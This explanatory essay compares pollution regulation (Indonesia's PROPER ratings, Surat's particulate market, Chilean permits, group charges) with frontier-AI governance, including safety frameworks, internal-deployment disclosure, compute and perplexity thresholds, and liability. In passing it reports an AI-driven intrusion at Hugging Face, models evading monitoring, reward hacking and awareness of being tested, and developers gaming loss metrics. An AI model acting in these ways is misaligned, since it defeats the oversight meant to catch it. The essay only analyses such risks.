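A regulator that learns of a violation, from an employee or through its own visits, may still be unable to punish it. Indonesia's environmental agency, BAPEDAL, was in this position in the early 1990s. *What Kinds of Firms Are More Sensitive to Public Disclosure Programs* (García, Afsah and Sterner, 2008) reports that the agency had never imposed a fine and that the authorities lost 90% of their environmental and health cases in court. In 1995 the agency began to rate factories and publish the ratings, so that neighbours, customers, banks and newspapers could put pressure on polluters.

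Publication replaces the fine in Becker's inequality with whatever the firm loses when other people react. If that loss is R, the firm complies when

p × R ≥ g,

where p is now the chance that a violation leads to a bad rating. Suppose a factory gains $1 million by switching off its filter and would lose $4 million in business if its customers found out. It keeps the filter on if the chance of a bad rating is at least one in four. The regulator does not need a court, but it still needs some way of finding out about the violation, and it needs an audience that cares.

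### Why silence can give a firm away

Firms with good news often publish it voluntarily. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that this can push almost every other firm into publishing too. Suppose a product is equally likely to be low, medium or high quality, worth $30, $60 or $90 to a buyer. Each firm knows its product's quality and can prove it at no cost.

If every firm stayed silent, buyers would pay the average value, $60. A firm with a high-quality product would do better by proving its quality and charging $90. Buyers would then realise that a silent firm's product was of medium or low quality, and would pay only $45 for it. Firms with medium-quality products would therefore prove their quality and charge $60. This process, which economists call unravelling, leaves only the low-quality firms, and buyers pay them $30 whether or not they stay silent.

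The process never starts if firms cannot prove their claims, because every firm would then say its product was excellent, and buyers would ignore all those claims and pay $60.

Unravelling also stops early if buyers do not know whether a firm has any information to reveal, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose only half of all firms have tested their products, and a firm cannot prove that it has not. Buyers who meet a silent firm cannot tell whether it has no results or bad ones. On average its product is worth

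(1/2 × $60 + 1/6 × $30) / (1/2 + 1/6) = $52.50,

where 1/2 is the share of firms that have not tested and 1/6 is the share that have tested and found low quality. A firm with a bad result gains $22.50 by hiding it. If 90% of firms had tested, buyers would pay $37.50 for a silent firm's product, and the gain from hiding a bad result would fall to $7.50. A regulator can remove the gain altogether by making every firm run the same test, because buyers then know that a silent firm has a result.

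Disclosing facts about a firm, even proven ones, has no effect if nobody acts on them. A paper mill's customers may not care how much it pollutes a river 500 miles away, and the people who live by the river may not buy its paper.

### Indonesia's colour ratings

Under the Indonesian programme, PROPER, the agency chose which plants to rate rather than relying on factories to volunteer information, and it published the results even if the plants objected. *What Is PROPER?* (Makarim, Ridho and colleagues, 1995) describes the first round, which covered water pollution from 187 plants.

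| Rating | Meaning | Plants in June 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | Meets high international standards, with clean technology and little waste | 0 |
| Green | Pollutes at least 50% less than the law allows and keeps good records | 5 |
| Blue | Meets the legal limits | 61 |
| Red | Makes some effort but breaks the limits | 115 |
| Black | Makes no effort or causes serious damage | 6 |

The agency told each plant its rating privately in June 1995 and gave it until December to improve before it published the ratings. The five-colour scale was easier for the public to understand than tables of measurements, and it gave plants more credit for partial progress than a pass-or-fail rating would have.

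The ratings began with the plants' own monthly reports. If a plant reported a violation, the agency accepted the report. If it reported compliance, officials compared the report with inspection records, or inspected the plant if there were none. A plant that exceeded the limit for one pollutant in one month out of six could not be rated Blue.

PROPER therefore replaced enforcement through the courts but still needed inspectors. García and colleagues put its cost at $740 per firm a year, with 65% spent on monitoring and inspection and another 15% on laboratory tests. In an earlier paper, the same three researchers put the cost at about $350.

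### How much pollution fell

That earlier paper, *Public Disclosure of Industrial Pollution* (García López, Sterner and Afsah, 2004), is the main evaluation of the programme. It compares plants in PROPER with plants outside it that had taken part in an older clean-rivers programme, using monthly readings from two years before PROPER's launch to two years after. One of its two measures is biochemical oxygen demand, the amount of oxygen needed to break down the waste in a plant's water. The paper has readings of this for 76 plants in PROPER and 56 outside it.

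PROPER cut this measure by about 32% among plants with poor records. It fell by 16% about a month after a plant joined, and by a further 19% from the sixth month. The second measure, chemical oxygen demand, fell by 33%. Plants with good records showed no immediate response, and their later improvement disappeared in some versions of the analysis.

A plant can lower its readings by diluting its waste with more water. García López and colleagues had incomplete data on water flows, but these showed an increase of only about 10%. With concentrations down by 32%, total pollution would still have fallen by about a quarter.

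The ratings also improved. Of the 168 plants that the agency rated in every main round, 35% met the legal limits in June 1995, 42% in December 1995 and 52% in July 1997. The share fell to 45% by June 1998, during the Asian financial crisis, and the programme then shut down until 2002.

### Did publicity cause the fall?

The agency picked large polluters rather than a random sample of plants, and picked them in clusters to save on inspectors' travel. García López and colleagues found no systematic difference between these plants and the comparison group, and they allowed each industry its own trend. But plants in the chosen clusters may have come under other local pressures at the same time. Shakeb Afsah, one of the three evaluators, had helped design PROPER.

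False reporting could explain part of the fall. At plants with poor records, self-reported readings of biochemical oxygen demand were 13% lower than those taken by officials. García López and colleagues adjusted for this gap but assumed it stayed the same after the ratings began, when plants had more reason to lie. But only 27% of the readings at these plants were self-reported. New false reporting could account for the whole effect only if self-reported readings fell by roughly three-quarters while official ones did not change.

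The effect of publicity is hard to separate from that of the rest of the programme. Plants in PROPER also received inspections, advice and a hint that tougher regulation was coming. Pollution from the first 187 plants began to fall months before the public saw any ratings, so the initial fall cannot have been a response to actual complaints or lost sales. The plants may have feared what would happen in December, or they may have learned something in June.

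Afsah, Blackman and Ratunanda (2004), in *How Do Public Disclosure Pollution Control Programs Work?*, support the second explanation. They surveyed factory managers and concluded that PROPER worked largely by teaching managers about their own plants' emissions and how to reduce them. Each plant received a one-page checklist with its rating, and managers said this had alerted them to problems. But they also found that outside pressure contributed, so giving managers the same information in private might have achieved much less.

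The pattern of responses fits both explanations. García and colleagues found that plants with some foreign ownership were 35 percentage points more likely than private Indonesian plants to improve their rating over two years. Of the plants initially rated Red, seven of the eight foreign-owned ones improved, compared with 25 of the 72 private Indonesian ones. Foreign owners had fewer political connections and more to fear from the international press. They also had better access to technology and credit, and a head office abroad might have learned from the rating what its local managers were doing. In the first six months, plants on the crowded island of Java were 20 percentage points more likely to improve than those in thinly populated provinces, which suggests pressure from neighbours. Workforce size made no difference.

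### When a rating becomes a shield

Indonesia revived PROPER in 2002 and extended it to air pollution and hazardous waste. Lee interviewed managers at 18 of the firms between 2009 and 2010 for *Information Disclosure and Environmental Regulation*. Sixteen called the programme a major reason for their environmental improvements. One petrochemical company had to report on 37 measures and lost its Blue rating because of ammonia in the waste from its staff canteen. It later spent more than $700,000 on equipment to recover gas it had been burning off, and earned the money back within a year.

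Hardly any of this came from outside pressure. The managers had seen no effect on their firms' share prices, and most had never had a dispute with local people over pollution. Managers and environmental groups both said that Indonesian consumers chose products by price. But some managers expected foreign investors to ask about ratings in the future.

The environmental groups thought the ratings made their work harder. In 2006 Indonesia's largest environmental organisation sued the mining company Newmont over waste it was dumping in the sea. Newmont told the court that another of its mines had a rating above the legal standard, and it won the case. An executive of the organisation believed the rating had been a major factor.

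The agency published only the colours and refused to give these groups the underlying data. Some suspected that firms were buying their ratings. Lee could not establish whether they were right, but the agency could not easily prove them wrong without releasing the data. In 2006 the agency introduced a "Blue Minus" rating for firms that almost complied, and counted them as compliant in its announcements. Excluding Blue Minus firms, the share of firms meeting the standard fell from 52% in 2004–05 to 34% in 2008–09, although the agency said it had also become stricter about awarding Blue.

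### AI safety frameworks as public promises

Several laws now require safety frameworks and model reports, which together should let outsiders compare what a company promised with what it did. A model report, often called a system card, gives the test results for a particular model.

Several groups score developers on such documents. In October 2023 a team led by Stanford University researchers published the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which checked ten developers against 100 indicators. The best of them met 54. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, graded seven developers. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got more than a D for its plans to control AI that surpasses humans. These scorecards depend mainly on what companies publish or choose to tell the graders, whereas PROPER spent four-fifths of its budget on checking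 such information.

Missing results are also hard to interpret. If a model report leaves out a test of whether the model can help with biological weapons, the developer may have run the test and disliked the result, or may never have run it. This is Dye's problem, and a common list of required tests would do much to solve it.

Outsiders have nevertheless accused developers of breaking their promises. In August 2025 xAI published a safety policy and then released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1. Drew writes in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that the model violated the policy. The watchdog AI Lab Watch had spotted the violation.

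In February 2026 another watchdog, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking both its own framework and California's SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classified the model as a high cybersecurity risk but, the group said, had not put the required safeguards in place. According to AllMind's *OpenAI appears to have violated California’s AI safety law*, OpenAI replied that the model did not need them. The Midas Project argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. The California Attorney General's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but at that point an investigation was only a possibility.

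The two sides disagreed about what OpenAI's own framework required. A factory in Indonesia could not argue this way, because the agency both set the criteria and applied them. A developer's promise would be easier to enforce if it specified the test score that triggers each safeguard and someone outside the company settled disputes about the wording.

A serious failure may also fall outside the rules. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 triggered neither the disclosure nor the enforcement provisions of SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cites Politico. KQED reported that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion on its own. Officials could still demand answers, and on 4 August a group of states sent OpenAI a letter about the attack, which had involved more than 17,000 actions (Iowa Attorney General,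 2026). OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules. Later that month it asked California for more regulation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

A government could publish ratings of developers based on its own checks, as Indonesia did with factories. Customers might not react much, since most choose a model for its abilities and price, and a catastrophe would mostly harm other people. Employees, investors and public-sector buyers may care more. The Newmont case suggests that a rating should apply only to the model the government tested, so that the developer could not use it to defend a different one.

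### Models used inside the company

Published ratings and model reports contain the least information about models that a company uses only internally, which may be its most powerful. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes questions for developers to answer. The questions focus on models that do sensitive work such as AI research, writing training data or maintaining the company's core systems, even if the public can also use them.

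| Subject | Example of what to disclose | Main risk of publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How far internal models surpass public ones | Rivals speed up their own work |
| Usage | What share of changes to the training system a human expert reviews | Competitors learn how the company works |
| Safety measures | How the company has tried to fool its own monitoring | Attackers, or the models themselves, learn to evade it |
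| Governance | Who may use the models, and for what | The company avoids looking for bad news |

Charnock and colleagues would deal with most of these risks by giving different readers different amounts of detail. The public would get a summary, while regulators and trusted evaluators such as METR would get the full account. Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change, because reports tied only to model releases would miss what happens between them.

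The last risk in the table is the hardest to avoid. Suppose the firm in the earlier example does not yet know whether its product is worth $30, $60 or $90. If the law makes firms publish every result, a firm that tests can charge $60 on average. But buyers will know that a silent firm has not tested, so they will pay it $60 as well, and the firm has no reason to spend even $1 on testing. If firms can hide bad results and buyers think that half of firms have tested, a firm that tests can expect $67.50 on average, while one that does not gets $52.50. The right to hide bad results therefore encourages testing. To get both testing and disclosure, the law has to require firms to run the test as well as publish its result.

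A law cannot list every question a careful company should ask about its own models. For reviews that go beyond the required tests, Charnock and colleagues suggest that outside evaluators could agree to keep their findings confidential. That would make companies more willing to cooperate, but the public could not react to the findings. A compromise would be to publish who did the review, what they had access to and whether the company fixed any problems they found.

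Reports about internal models are also hard to verify. Charnock and colleagues think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could be used against them later. This seems optimistic, since the record can only hurt a company if somebody obtains evidence that contradicts it. Giving outsiders direct access is more convincing. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR examine their most capable internal models for a joint report on the risks.

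### Who decides what stays secret

Companies often have good reasons for secrecy, but they can also use those reasons to hide poor work. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, study this conflict in algorithms that make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job. They treat the companies and public bodies that use these algorithms as agents of the public. A principal-agent problem arises when an agent, who is supposed to act for others, serves its own interests instead.

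Organisations that use algorithms to assess applicants usually say they keep them secret because competitors might copy them, or because applicants might "game" them by changing their behaviour to get a result they do not deserve. Both reasons can be true, but an organisation with a biased or careless algorithm would give the same ones. Cofone and Strandburg therefore argue that organisations should not be left to decide what to disclose.

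They would start with information that is safe to publish, such as error rates. Suppose a hiring algorithm wrongly rejects 5% of qualified men and 15% of qualified women. Publishing these rates would not help a competitor copy the algorithm or an applicant fool it, but they suggest that something is wrong. Such a large gap would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, and the company would have to justify either the gap or its secrecy. The company might next describe its training data, perhaps to a limited audience. Applicants, competitors and the general public want different information and would use it differently, so the danger of telling one group does not justify withholding the information from all of them.

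The same approach could work for a frontier developer's safeguards. A company could publish how often outside testers got past its filters, but not how they did it. If the rate was high, or if the company refused to give one, a regulator could demand the details in private. Without such a step, some companies' need for secrecy protects the others, because outsiders cannot tell whether a company is withholding information for security or to hide a bad result.

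Charnock and colleagues accept that, for now, developers will decide what to make public and what to share privately. Cofone and Strandburg's argument seems to support giving that decision to someone else. An official who read the whole document could reject a redaction that protected only the company's reputation. Illinois would have to change its law to give its officials the unredacted audit reports.

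## Rules based on what is cheap to measure

An official needs expertise and wide access to judge whether a firm took enough care, but much less of both to read a meter. Some rules therefore replace the judgment about care with a proxy, a quantity that officials can measure with an instrument or a simple count.

Firms can improve the proxy without reducing the harm. Suppose the factory spends $1 million a year on its filter, with $200,000 going to electricity and the rest to new filter bags and dust disposal. A regulator that reads only the electricity meter can make the owner keep the fan running, but the owner can still leave out the bags and save $800,000 a year.

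More generally, a firm that pays a charge of t for each unit of the proxy will take a step to lower it if

c ≤ t × Δm,

where c is the cost of the step and Δm is the amount by which it lowers the proxy. The harm that the step prevents does not appear in the inequality, so a good proxy has to move with the harm. It also has to be cheap to read and hard to fake, because otherwise tampering may be the cheapest step of all.

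### The particulate market in Surat

In 2019, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, whose private auditors had been inventing readings, tried such a rule in the city of Surat. It launched the world's first market in permits to emit particulates (soot and dust), which Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2025) designed with the Board and describe in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries*. The Board made 318 large coal-burning plants install monitors that measured their emissions continuously. To test the market, it randomly assigned 162 plants to it and left the other 156 under the old rules, which limited the concentration of particulates in chimney gas and relied on occasional visits.

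The market worked as follows:

1. The Board capped the plants' total emissions for each period of four to six weeks. A permit covered one kilogram and expired when the period ended.
2. The Board gave away 80% of the permits in proportion to the capacity of each plant's boiler and heater, and offered the other 20% at auction.
3. Plants traded permits, mainly in weekly auctions, at prices between 5 and 100 rupees. The Board promised to buy spare permits at the lower price and sell extra ones at the higher price.
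4. After each period, plants had a week for final trades. A plant that was still short paid 200 rupees per missing permit, which the Board took from a deposit.

The market ran for ten periods between September 2019 and April 2021, with a long break for a Covid lockdown. Plants held enough permits in 99% of cases, counting each plant in each period separately. Before the market, only 66% of the same plants had met the concentration limit. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a plant can comply with the market by buying permits instead of cleaning its gas. Emissions are a better test, and they were 20% to 30% lower at plants in the market than at plants outside it.

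Part of this reduction came from a tighter limit. The Board first set the cap at 280 tons a month, assuming that every plant ran at full capacity and polluted as much as the old rules allowed. Once it had better data from the monitors, it lowered the cap in steps to 170 tons. Greenstone and colleagues also attribute part of the reduction to better compliance and to an initial cap that was stricter in practice than the old rules. The experiment cannot show how much a strictly enforced concentration limit would have achieved.

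Trading made the reduction cheaper. Greenstone and colleagues illustrate this with two real plants under invented names. If each had to keep its emissions to 1,090 kg, removing one more kilogram would cost Surat Polyfilm about 6 rupees and Mahadev Textiles about 14. At a permit price of 11.25 rupees, Polyfilm would cut its emissions to 366 kg and sell 724 permits to Mahadev, which would emit 1,814 kg. Total emissions would stay the same, but Polyfilm would gain 2,533 rupees and Mahadev 1,279. The researchers used thousands of bids to estimate every plant's costs and found that the market cut the running cost of pollution control by 11% for the same emissions.

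The bids also revealed some of the plants' private information about their costs. The Board inferred from low permit prices that pollution was cheap to reduce, and it tightened the cap. If the Board had negotiated with the plants instead, a plant that foresaw this would have exaggerated its costs. In the market, 95% of plants each received permits for less than 1% of the cap, so hardly any could influence the price by bidding dishonestly. A similar market for a handful of AI developers would lack this protection.

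### Fines, missing readings and nine years of preparation

In an earlier randomised trial, plants that installed the monitors polluted as much as plants that did not, because the law allowed penalties based only on samples collected in person. In the market, a reading above a plant's permits led to a fine set by formula. Permits never cost more than about 16 rupees at auction and the fine was 200 rupees, so a plant gained by holding too few permits only if its chance of paying the fine was below 8%.

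Two plants held too few permits to cover their emissions in the first period. One emitted 3,928 kg with permits for 3,456 kg and paid its fine, which was 94,400 rupees according to the formula. The other emitted 4,716 kg with permits for 1,456 kg and had not paid its deposit. The Board ordered it to close. It reopened two weeks later, after paying the deposit and a penalty of 652,000 rupees, more than ten times what the permits would have cost.

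Greenstone and colleagues believe that these early fines convinced the other plants that the Board would enforce the rules. The experiment could not test this directly, because every plant in the market faced the same enforcement. In the second case, the formula was not enough by itself. The penalty was more than three times the usual deposit of 200,000 rupees, and the Board collected it only after using its old power to close a plant.

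A plant might try to avoid fines by switching off its monitor, so the Board filled gaps in the data with high estimates and raised them as more readings went missing. Suppose a plant emits 60 kg on a day when its filter is off, and so needs 60 permits. Switching off the monitor too would save the plant 15 permits if the Board assumed 45 kg for a missing day, but the plant would need 20 extra permits if the Board assumed 80 kg.

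Plants in the market reported more of their data than plants outside it. But the rule treated all gaps in the data alike, including those caused by power cuts, and it overcharged plants that had stayed shut after the lockdown. The Board gave these plants extra permits when they complained. Without those permits, the compliance rate would have been 97%.

Missing data also explain why the estimated fall in emissions is a range, since the estimate depends on how the researchers fill the gaps. Like the Chinese power plants under the strictest limits, plants in the market had more to gain from a monitor that read low. If some of them tampered with their monitors, the true reduction was smaller than estimated.

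The monitors weighed all particles together, although the finest do the most damage to health. A cyclone, a cheap device that spins dust out of the gas, removes 60% to 90% of particulates by weight but no more than 40% of the fine ones. Greenstone and colleagues estimate that a market covering all of Surat's 906 eligible plants and cutting emissions by 30% would have benefits 26 to 215 times its costs, depending on which study of air pollution and mortality they use. This estimate assumes that fine particles would also fall by 30%.

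Preparing the market took nine years. The researchers proposed it to India's state regulators in 2010, when the country had no technical standards for the monitors. A government panel drafted them in 2013, and a new industry then had to develop to install and maintain the equipment. Monitoring costs about $5,000 per plant each year. Greenstone and colleagues report that the Board has since brought the comparison plants into the market and opened a second market in Ahmedabad.

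### Boiler capacity in Chile

Chile had tried a market for particulates before Surat, but could not monitor emissions well enough to base permits on them, so it used boiler capacity instead. Anyone can read a boiler's capacity from its specifications, and a large boiler is hard to hide. But capacity is a poor measure of how much pollution leaves the chimney.

Suppose two plants have identical boilers, and one installs a scrubber that removes 95% of the particulates. The other plant then emits twenty times as much, yet both need the same number of permits. In the inequality above, Δm is zero for the scrubber, so no permit price would give a plant a reason to buy one. Plants usually remove particulates after burning the fuel, so plants in the Chilean market got no credit for the cheapest ways of cleaning up. They got none for changing fuels either. When the price of natural gas fell, many plants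 switched to it, boiler capacity became an even poorer guide to pollution, and the market eventually shut down.

Surat also used boiler capacity, but only to divide the free permits among plants. An inaccurate measure did less damage there because plants that received too few permits could buy more. Most plants emitted between 50% and 200% of their free allocation.

### Charging every firm for the total

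Sometimes a regulator can measure the total pollution from a group of firms but not each firm's share. In 1988 the economist Kathleen Segerson proposed charging every firm for the total. When any firm releases one more unit of pollution, every firm pays the full marginal damage, which is the harm done by that unit.

Suppose three factories each release 100 tons of waste a year into a river, and each ton does $1,000 of damage. The regulator measures the waste only downstream, where the waste from all three has mixed. It charges every factory $1,000 for each ton it finds there. A factory that cuts a ton saves $1,000 on its own bill, so it keeps cutting until the next ton would cost more than that. Let the cost of cutting x tons be 10x² dollars for factory A, 12.5x² for B and 25x² for C.

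| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tons cut | 50 | 40 | 20 | 110 |
| Cost of the cuts | $25,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $55,000 |
| Charge for the remaining 190 tons | $190,000 | $190,000 | $190,000 | $570,000 |

These are the best cuts for society, and the regulator did not need to know any factory's costs or emissions. Splitting the damage equally would work less well, because a factory would then save only $333 for each ton it cut, so it would cut a third as much.

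But the factories pay $570,000 for $190,000 of damage, which might drive some out of business. A factory with only $100,000 in assets would lose everything at 190 tons whether or not it cut its own waste, so the charge would give it no reason to cut. Segerson's solution is to charge firms only for total pollution above a target and pay them when the total is below it. With a target of 190 tons, the factories pay nothing if all three make the best cuts, and each still saves $1,000 for every ton it cuts. But the regulator has to know roughly what the cuts cost to choose that target. If it chose 250 tons, it would pay the factories a total of $180,000 a year.

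The payments also give the factories a reason to collude. Every ton below the target earns the three factories $3,000 in total, so together they can profit from cuts that cost far more than the damage they prevent. If they colluded, A and B would stop polluting and C would cut 60 tons. The factories would spend another $260,000 on cuts and collect $450,000 from the government, but the extra cuts would prevent only $150,000 of damage.

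Firms also pay for accidents they could not prevent. If B's filter breaks and releases 30 more tons, A and C each owe another $30,000. They may then start watching B, which helps the regulator, but they may also persuade a court or a minister that the charge is unfair.

A group charge could in principle cover AI harms that nobody can trace to one model, such as fraud using messages written by chatbots. Without a target, ten developers would together pay ten times the damage, because each would be charged for all of it. For rare catastrophes, total damage would stay at zero for years however careless the developers were, so it would give them little warning of what they might owe.

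### Training compute as a trigger

The American state laws base their threshold on training compute, which is fairly easy to check. A cluster of 50,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second passes the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days. An official can check a developer's figure against the number of chips it used, its electricity use and the length of the training run.

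Compute is less reliable as a guide to danger. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations this year would take about 7 × 10²⁵ next year, and would fall below the threshold with the same abilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many used far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Anthropic would still count as a frontier developer if any of its models passed the threshold, but duties tied to each frontier model would not apply to those below it. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations for presuming that a model poses systemic risk.

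Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that such laws assume AI improves mainly through larger pretraining runs, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. The warning suited its time. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's figures show little progress in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, but rapid progress from GPT-5.3 onwards.

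A rough measure does limited damage when it only triggers duties such as reporting. A developer will not weaken a model worth $500 million to avoid $5 million in reporting costs. A rule that forbids the model would cost the developer the full $500 million, so it would have much more reason to look for a way around the measure.

### Pacing AI by perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a limit of that kind. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should agree not to pass certain levels of perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models better. On 30 November the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the proposal would use perplexity alongside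 other tests, and that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. For a text of N tokens, the model's loss is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(i),

where p(i) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e to the power L, and lower is better. OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss itself. The third column below converts it to a typical probability, assuming natural logarithms.

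| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki's best argument, which concerns the last row, is that a limit on loss could stop developers before they reach abilities they do not know how to look for. Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, so developers may not have tests for the next ones. Benchmarks of particular skills also go out of date within a few years, whereas researchers have used perplexity since well before GPT-3.5.

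Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches a model to do things such as write code and solve science problems. IT之家 gives Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of an index of general capability:

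| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Like the scrubber in Chile, reinforcement learning leaves the proxy unchanged, but it can add to the danger. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to seek high scores or pursue the wrong goals. Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity does not capture progress outside pretraining.

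Loss may not track every harm. Anthropic's larger recent models scored better on an automated test for misaligned behaviour, with ratings falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that this improvement is harder to interpret because models have also become more aware of being tested.

Kaplan also considers loss easy to game. A developer would want its model to look weak here, which is easier to arrange than the good results most safety tests reward. Suppose a model's total loss on a text of 1,000 tokens is 800, an average of 0.80. If the developer splits the same text into 900 longer tokens, the average rises to 0.89, even though the model predicts the text equally well. The regulator could prevent this by measuring loss per character. It would be harder to stop a developer from leaving material that resembles the test out of the training data.

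InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's losses because OpenAI measured them on its own internal code. A regulator with access to the weights could run the test itself on a secret text. But Pachocki's proposal does not specify the monitoring milestone or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), which cites Reuters. The proposal also sets no penalty for crossing a limit. Until someone attaches a consequence to the published losses, firms have no penalty to avoid by keeping them within the limit, as was the case with the readings from Surat's monitors before the market opened.

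Kaplan would instead combine several measures, including capability scores after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and auditors based inside the companies. These measure the danger more directly but need much more audit capacity. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most useful for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Even auditors with good access may be unable to show the public what they found. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

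A regulator could use the cheap measures to decide where to send such auditors, choosing any developer whose model crossed a threshold for compute, loss or capability. A developer that used more reinforcement learning to avoid crossing the loss threshold might still cross one of the other two. A mistaken reading would then lead to an unnecessary audit, which costs far less than stopping a harmless model.

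## Liability and insurance

Under liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes and decides for itself what to improve, whereas a regulator that relies on a measure that is cheap to collect has to decide this in advance. The firm uses what it knows about its own risks to compare the cost of each precaution with the payments it would avoid. Courts act only after harm has occurred, so nobody has to inspect the firm beforehand.

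Suppose a filter costs $1 million a year at each of two factories. Without it, one factory would do $3 million of damage to nearby crops, and the other, in a desert, would do $200,000. A regulator that cannot tell them apart has to treat them alike. If it requires filters at both, the desert factory spends $800,000 more than its filter is worth. If it requires none, the crop damage exceeds the cost of a filter by $2 million. If both factories have to pay for their damage, the one near the crops runs its filter and the one in the desert does not, which is the best result for society.

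In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability works better than safety rules when firms know more than regulators about their risks. Liability is also cheaper to run, because courts deal only with firms that cause harm, while inspectors also have to visit firms that don't. Safety rules work better when firms could not pay for the harm, or would probably escape a lawsuit because the harm appears years later or has no obvious source. Shavell concluded that governments should often use both.

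Some features of frontier AI strengthen the case for liability, while others weaken it. Developers know more than officials about their models, but some may underestimate the risks. Victims may be able to trace a break-in by an AI agent, but seldom a fraud that used a chatbot.

### Firms that cannot pay

A firm that cares only about money takes a precaution if

c ≤ q × Δh × min(H, W),

where c is the yearly cost of the precaution, Δh is how much it lowers the yearly chance of harm, H is the size of the harm, W is what the firm has to lose, and q is the chance that the victims win in court.

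Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, an expected loss of $100 million. Its developer has $10 billion in assets, so even if the victims are certain to win, it expects to pay only $10 million. A $30 million precaution that halved the risk would reduce expected harm by $50 million but the developer's expected liability by only $5 million, so the developer does not take it. Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. The developer would need at least $60 billion in assets for the precaution to pay for itself.

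Alphabet and Microsoft have more than that, so liability could work for them at this scale, but it would not work for a much larger disaster. Suppose the risk were a one-in-100,000 chance of $10 trillion of harm, which is also an expected loss of $100 million. A company with $500 billion would expect to pay $5 million, and would gain only $2.5 million by halving the risk. Much of an AI company's value also depends on its prospects, which a catastrophe could destroy before the victims collected anything. A start-up that will go bankrupt unless it releases its model soon has even less to lose from a lawsuit.

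### What victims have to prove

Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so victims need evidence of what it did. Under strict liability, they have to prove only that the firm harmed them. Strict liability therefore seems better suited to cases where a firm's actions are hidden.

However, when a firm cannot pay in full, a negligence rule can give it a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does. If taking the precaution frees the developer above from liability, it saves the whole $10 million it expected to pay, instead of the half it would save under strict liability. It would therefore take an $8 million precaution under negligence but not under strict liability. This advantage depends on victims being able to prove carelessness. If they could do so only 40% of the time, the developer would save $4 million by being careful, which is less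 than the $5 million it would save under strict liability.

The two rules also treat a careful firm differently. Even with the precaution, the model causes $50 million of expected harm a year. Suppose it earns its developer $40 million a year after all other costs, and the developer could pay for any harm. The developer would withdraw the model under strict liability, because it would expect to lose $10 million a year, but would keep selling it under negligence, because it owes nothing for accidents that happen despite reasonable care.

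Whether withdrawal is good for society depends on how much other people gain from the model. If they gain another $60 million a year, withdrawing it costs society $50 million. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence liability partly because courts can consider such benefits when they decide what care was reasonable.

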